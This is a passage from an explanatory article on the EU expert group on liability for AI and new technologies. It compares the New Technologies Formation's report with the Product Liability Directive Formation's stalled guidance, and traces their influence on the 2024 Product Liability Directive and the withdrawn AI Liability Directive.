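The commentary shows that several questions were contested, including whether strict liability should fall on the owner or user of a technology or on its producer. Some argued for the producer, since most accidents with automated cars will result from malfunctions and not from human error. The arguments for the owner were that the owner decides when and where to use the car and benefits from it, and that producers would pass on their insurance costs in the price anyway. The members resolved this by replacing the traditional categories of owner, user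 and keeper with the frontend and backend operators of key finding 11.

The members also considered an alternative to key finding 24. A company that followed the safety rules would have been presumed not to be at fault or not to have caused the damage. The members preferred to shift the burden of proof to companies that break the rules. This helps victims, and they thought the technology changes too fast for compliance to justify such a presumption. A producer may have to react to a new threat before any lawmaker does.

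The members did not reach a final conclusion on what counts as misbehaviour by a machine. The question arises because in many countries an employer is liable for a helper only if the helper misbehaved. The members discussed it "in some depth" and then adopted the answer that seemed most convincing, which became key finding 19. The wording of the finding does not reflect their uncertainty, so a reader who looks only at the list of key findings will overestimate how settled some of them were.

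### Did the report cover too much?

Bertolini and Episcopo criticize the NTF's method, as well as its mandate, for lumping together very different things. They point out that the law already has separate rules for doctors, financial intermediaries, drivers and nuclear operators, and they see no reason to put them all under one regime just because they use AI. They would have preferred the NTF to analyze one class of applications at a time. In their view, the NTF distinguished only between high and low risk, and did so too vaguely for anyone to know in advance which rules apply.

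They also question the NTF's decision to reserve strict liability mainly for machines that move in public spaces and to treat smart-home appliances as unsuitable for it. A smart-home application could set a house on fire and kill the guests, who never agreed to the risk. Software that does not control a machine can also do serious damage, for example in medical diagnosis or high-frequency trading.

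The NTF conceded in key finding 4 that no single solution could suit every risk, and it offered a set of options. Its general rules lead to different results for different products. The members would require automated cars to record data, for instance, but not an AI-equipped doll, because recording a child's conversations would harm privacy more than it would help prove anything. They favoured strict liability for a heavy delivery robot on the street but thought it might not be appropriate for a surgical robot, where patients have a claim in contract.

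The NTF spent much of its time on six individual applications, so it is also not quite right to say that it neglected them. But little of this work reached the final text, and blockchain got a single paragraph in the survey of existing law. Bertolini and Episcopo are more convincing when they criticize the uncertainty, because a company cannot tell from the words "significant harm" whether its product is above the threshold. The members partly accepted this, at least on who should be liable, where they wanted legislators to specify which operator must pay in which circumstances. Although this left the hardest choices to others, it was reasonable for a group that the Commission had asked for principles and not a draft law.

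### Publication

The law firm Hogan Lovells, writing after the European elections of May 2019, expected the report by the middle of that year. The members or their editors were still working on the text on or after 20 May, since they cite two directives on consumer contracts that the EU adopted that day. The report came out about six months after the last meeting, and no public explanation for the interval is known. The legal blog Inside Privacy and Mason Hayes & Curran both give 21 November 2019 as the publication date.

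## How did the Product Liability Directive Formation differ, and what came of each group's work?

The NTF and the Product Liability Directive Formation belonged to the same expert group and started in the same month, but they had little else in common. When the Commission published the NTF's report in November 2019, the other formation was still arguing about guidance that the Commission had hoped to issue by the middle of that year but never published.

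| | New Technologies Formation | Product Liability Directive Formation |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 16 individuals, 15 of them academic lawyers | Representatives of states and organisations, and private experts |
| Task | Advise on how liability law as a whole might change | Advise on how the 1985 directive applies today and where it has gaps |
| Managing departments | GROW, CNECT and JUST | GROW |
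| Meetings | Ten, from June 2018 to May 2019 | Four by mid-2019, then another in November 2019 |
| Authors of the texts | The members | Commission officials |
| Result | A report with 34 key findings | Two working papers and no guidance |

### Who sat on the other formation?

A lawyer who attended the first meeting described the members as "representatives of Member States and EFTA states, organisations and private experts" in *Commission expert group discusses reform of the EU Product Liability Directive*, a 2018 post on the law firm Freshfields' blog. The EFTA states are Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland, which trade closely with the EU but do not belong to it.

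Apart from Freshfields, the confirmed participants are Cooley, Universidad Carlos III de Madrid and Eurosmart, a digital security trade association whose members include Infineon, Samsung and Thales. Cooley described its partner Rod Freeman as an adviser to major technology companies on product launches, compliance and litigation. The full membership was larger and included governments.

It is unclear whether BEUC, the umbrella organisation of European consumer groups, had a seat. BEUC's *Product Liability 2.0* (2020) recounts the expert group's history without mentioning any role for BEUC, which is weak evidence that it did not. But the minutes of the first meeting, as Freshfields quotes them, include the argument that consumers are "in a weak position" to prove causation and that new technology will make this worse.

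### Disagreement from the first meeting

The European Commission concluded its review of the 1985 directive with its *Report on the Application of the Council Directive* (2018). It called the directive "an adequate tool" but wanted to clarify terms such as "product", "defect" and "damage", and promised comprehensive guidance. The courts had provided little help with digital products. Researchers working for the Commission found 798 product liability claims from 2000 to 2016, but only one court case specifically about a new digital technology, a data storage unit in Bulgaria.

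If the owner of a domestic robot adds a software module from another company and the robot then injures someone, the robot's maker can argue that the defect did not exist when the robot went on sale, and the software company can argue that software is not a product and so falls outside the directive. BEUC regarded separately downloaded software as the most problematic case, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), which accompanied the proposal for a new directive.

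The members first met on 8 June 2018 and disagreed about whether software was a product, the law firm Jones Day reported that year. They all accepted safety legislation as the starting point for deciding what counts as a defect. Some thought producers owed no diligence beyond what that legislation required, while others wanted to treat any damage as a sign of a defect. They could not agree on the burden of proof, or on whether the directive should cover purely financial loss.

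Other questions concerned particular industries. Someone injured by a 3D-printed part might blame the person who printed it, the printer's manufacturer or importer, or the supplier of the design. For medicines, the members discussed whether a court should weigh a drug's benefits against its side effects, and whether the ten-year limit on claims should be extended to 20 years. The Freshfields lawyer pointed out that guidance could not change time limits or the burden of proof, which would take new legislation.

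### The guidance that never came

The formation had met four times by mid-2019, according to Hogan Lovells. Commission officials drafted a concept paper for the guidance, arranged by terms such as "producer" and "causation", and revised it several times in response to the members' comments. The officials also wrote a summary of the issues on which the experts "could not reach a consensus". Neither paper represented an official Commission position.

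Hogan Lovells expected the guidance to be published by mid-2019 and the members to meet again only after that. The members met on 5 November, but the guidance had still not been published. Orgalim, an association of European technology manufacturers, then expected it in the first half of 2020. In 2022, the European Commission acknowledged that it had never finished the guidance.

The members had disagreed about what the existing directive meant. Some argued that it covered only software installed before the sale, others that it also covered software supplied separately. They also disagreed about whether a software developer was a "producer", and whether a company that substantially modifies a used product should count as the maker of a new one. The Commission thought that guidance would need broad consensus and so could confirm only narrow points, such as a manufacturer's liability for the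 software it installs before sale. Such guidance would not have helped the person injured by the robot with the added module.

By 2020 the discussion had moved on to new legislation. In *On the Product Liability Directive*, the association Eurosmart mentions hearing at expert group meetings that the Commission would recast the directive.

The formation's failure to agree on a text became part of the Commission's case for a new directive. In the public consultation of 2021–22, 71 of 110 businesses and business associations preferred no change in the law, and several asked for guidance instead. The Commission rejected that option and gave the formation's lack of consensus as a reason.

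### The two institutional observers

The annex to the NTF's report lists Cooley and Universidad Carlos III de Madrid as observers from the Product Liability Directive Formation, which gave the two formations one formal link. Under the Commission's general rules, observers may contribute to an expert group's discussions if the chair allows it, but they may not vote or help formulate its advice.

The report does not explain why the Commission or the NTF chose these two organisations, or what they contributed. They could have told the academics where the other formation was stuck. Cooley's presence also let a firm with technology clients see the academics' work, although the rules limited what it could do there. The Madrid university already had a professor in the NTF, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell.

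### What "independent" meant

The disclaimer in the NTF's report leaves responsibility for the contents with the authors. On 9 January 2020, Dirk Staudenmayer, a Commission official who headed the contract law unit at JUST, told the European Parliament's legal affairs committee that the report was not the Commission's official line and that the Commission did not yet have a position, according to Eurosmart's *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*.

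The New Technologies Formation was independent in the sense that its members did not speak for the Commission and the Commission had no obligation to follow them. The Commission was still involved in the work, since it had set the question and managed the group. The Product Liability Directive Formation had less control over its texts, because the Commission's staff wrote them.

### Scholars or stakeholders?

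The NTF produced one agreed text within about 18 months, while the Product Liability Directive Formation could not agree on the meaning of "product". Their tasks were too different for this to show that academics make better advisers. The NTF recommended changes that a legislature could still reject. Agreement in the other formation would have supported an interpretation of law already in force, which might have required some members or their clients to pay more compensation. The academics could also offer a range of options, whereas guidance has to give one answer.

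Stakeholders brought knowledge that a group of law professors might lack. Eurosmart, for instance, warned that insurers had too little data to set premiums for high-risk AI. It wanted liability capped if insurance became compulsory, so that the risks would be insurable. The NTF had an insurance researcher, but nobody who had to sell or buy such policies.

Industry stakeholders also disagreed among themselves. Eurosmart, an industry body, used its seat to argue that software should count as a product. It also wanted makers of AI systems to remain liable for vulnerabilities that appear after the sale, and it supported "logging by design", which the NTF had recommended as well. Orgalim, another industry body, saw no need to revise the directive at all. Hardware manufacturers had a reason to want software companies to share the liability, while software companies argued that they could not control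 how customers used their programs.

A mixed group is useful for finding such conflicts but poorly suited to writing guidance that needs everyone's consent. The Commission might have learned more from the NTF if more practitioners had commented on its drafts and the academics had still written the final text.

### From the report to a choice between operators and manufacturers

The Commission took up the NTF's work in its *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* of 19 February 2020. It credited the NTF with the idea of shifting the burden of proof to a company that breaks cybersecurity or safety rules. It also cited the NTF on strict liability for devices such as drones and delivery robots that expose the public to serious risks, and on cases where a company has failed to record the relevant data or will not share it.

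This is clear evidence that the NTF influenced the agenda, but the Commission committed to very little. It asked for views on strict liability and on easing the burden of proof, and said it was still considering the rules for lower-risk applications.

Interest groups drew opposite conclusions from the NTF's report. BEUC quoted it in support of reform and asked for more than the NTF had recommended, including a general reversal of the burden of proof. Orgalim also read the report but still thought the 1985 directive was fit for purpose.

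Parliament followed the NTF more closely. In October 2020 it proposed a regulation that would make operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable. The proposal adopted the NTF's terms "frontend operator" and "backend operator" and defined the latter almost as the NTF had in key finding 11.

*Next Generation EU Product Liability* (Wagner, 2024) reports that, after a controversial discussion between JUST and GROW, the Commission decided to update the liability of manufacturers rather than create a new liability for operators. Wagner, a law professor in Berlin, supports this decision, arguing that the manufacturer of a self-driving car should bear the cost of accidents because it decides how the car behaves, while the driver becomes a passenger. The NTF had also given producers a central role, but its proposal for strict liability of operators did not become EU law.

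### The members' later advice

Three members continued to advise the Commission after the NTF finished. The Commission called for two further studies, both completed in November 2020, according to Geistfeld and colleagues. Karner and Koch wrote a comparative study of liability for AI with Mark Geistfeld, an American scholar. Wendehorst and Yannic Duller examined safety and liability rules for software. Both studies quote the NTF's report repeatedly.

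In its 2022 impact assessment, the European Commission drew on the software study, citing Wendehorst on the safety duties that EU law had begun to impose on software providers, and on psychological harm as a form of personal injury. It also cited Machnikowski's 2016 book on product liability and his remarks at a 2021 European Law Institute webinar. These citations show that individual members influenced the assessment, partly through work that predates the NTF.

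Four former members (Koch, Machnikowski, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Wendehorst) then worked together at the institute. In January 2022 they and three other scholars answered the Commission's consultation on liability. Koch, Borghetti and colleagues (2022), in *ELI Response to the Public Consultation on Civil Liability*, cited the NTF's report as evidence that the directive needed modernising. The NTF had wanted victims of new technology to be no worse off than other victims. Koch and colleagues raised the reverse problem, questioning why someone hit by a self-driving car should have an easier claim than someone hit by an ordinary one. They also noted that the debate had largely ignored harms such as discrimination by recruitment software.

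According to the European Law Institute's *ELI Draft of a Revised Product Liability Directive*, Wendehorst had already written a tentative draft of a new directive, but the group had no time to discuss it before the January deadline. The group then developed it further, and the institute's council approved it on 5 July 2022, less than three months before the Commission published its own proposal. The draft probably came too late to determine the Commission's main choices, because officials had submitted their impact assessment for internal review on 4 March. The January response could have had more effect, but the timing alone does not prove that it did.

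The European Law Institute commented again after the proposal came out, in *European Commission's Proposal for a Revised Product Liability Directive* (2023). It welcomed the inclusion of software but regretted that the Commission had left redress between liable companies to national law. A company that has compensated a victim might then face stricter rules of evidence when trying to recover money from its supplier than the victim faced against the company. The final directive still leaves redress mainly to national law. Wagner writes that the tight timetable left "little to no time for discussion, let alone academic input", but mentions the institute's comments as an exception.

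### How much of the report is in the new directive?

Parliament and the Council adopted the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) in October 2024. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still apply to older products.

In the explanatory memorandum to its 2022 proposal, the European Commission names the NTF's report among the documents that analysed the old directive's shortcomings. The NTF's influence on the Commission's view of those shortcomings is therefore documented, but its influence on particular provisions is harder to establish, as two of its key findings on product liability show.

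The new directive closely follows key finding 14 on producers who still control updates after the sale. If a car's manufacturer sends out a faulty update, or fails to supply a security update needed to keep the car safe, it cannot escape liability by showing that the car was safe when it left the factory.

The Commission cited both the NTF's report and Eurosmart's criticism of the old defence when it discussed liability for software updates. Such liability had support in both formations, so the idea cannot be credited to either one alone.

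The directive departs from key finding 14 by generally letting producers keep the development risk defence, although member states may remove it under certain conditions. The Commission had considered a package that would abolish the defence and fully reverse the burden of proof, but feared that this would discourage innovation. It estimated that this package would add €42–83 million a year to producers' insurance costs, compared with €14–29 million for the milder package it preferred.

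In key finding 15, the NTF proposed reversing the burden of proving a defect if the victim would otherwise face disproportionate difficulties or costs. The directive similarly requires a court to presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what is to be presumed is at least likely. The producer can then try to rebut the presumption.

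However, the directive applies this rule to all products, including medicines and ordinary machinery. The Commission acknowledged that the expert group had identified AI and connected devices as a particular problem, but it rejected special rules for them because an AI-enabled toothbrush may be simple while a chemical product may be very complex. National courts had also eased the burden of proof in difficult cases before the NTF existed, and the EU's Court of Justice had accepted this. The similarity to key finding 15 therefore does not prove that the rule came from the NTF.

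The same caution applies to the NTF's proposals on recording data as evidence. Under the new directive, a court presumes a defect if the producer fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to by the court. But the directive does not require producers to create such records, so there may be nothing to disclose to a victim.

Compensation for lost data is an even weaker sign of influence. The NTF supported it in key finding 32, and the directive now covers the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. BEUC and Eurosmart had asked for something similar, so the provision could have come from any of them.

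The new directive passed quickly, and Wagner finds it puzzling that industry did not resist. Many businesses had opposed new legislation in the consultation before the proposal. Wagner suggests they may have lost interest in fighting it because many consumer goods now come from outside the EU, and the rules increasingly affect foreign manufacturers.

### The end of the AI Liability Directive

On the same day in September 2022, the Commission had also proposed the AI Liability Directive. It would have helped victims suing under national fault liability, including those suing businesses that use AI, by giving them access to evidence and, in some circumstances, a presumption of fault or causation. It was closer to the NTF's brief than the product liability reform was, because it concerned national tort law, but it was much more modest than the NTF's recommendations. Wagner notes that it created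 no new right to compensation.

In February 2025 the Commission announced in its work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. If a cleaning company's defective robot injures a visitor in an office building, the visitor can use the new Product Liability Directive against the robot's manufacturer. If the robot was sound but the company used it carelessly, the visitor must sue the company under national law, with no special EU rules on proving fault. National legislatures can still adopt the NTF's recommendations on fault and on strict liability for operators, but no EU law obliges them to do so.
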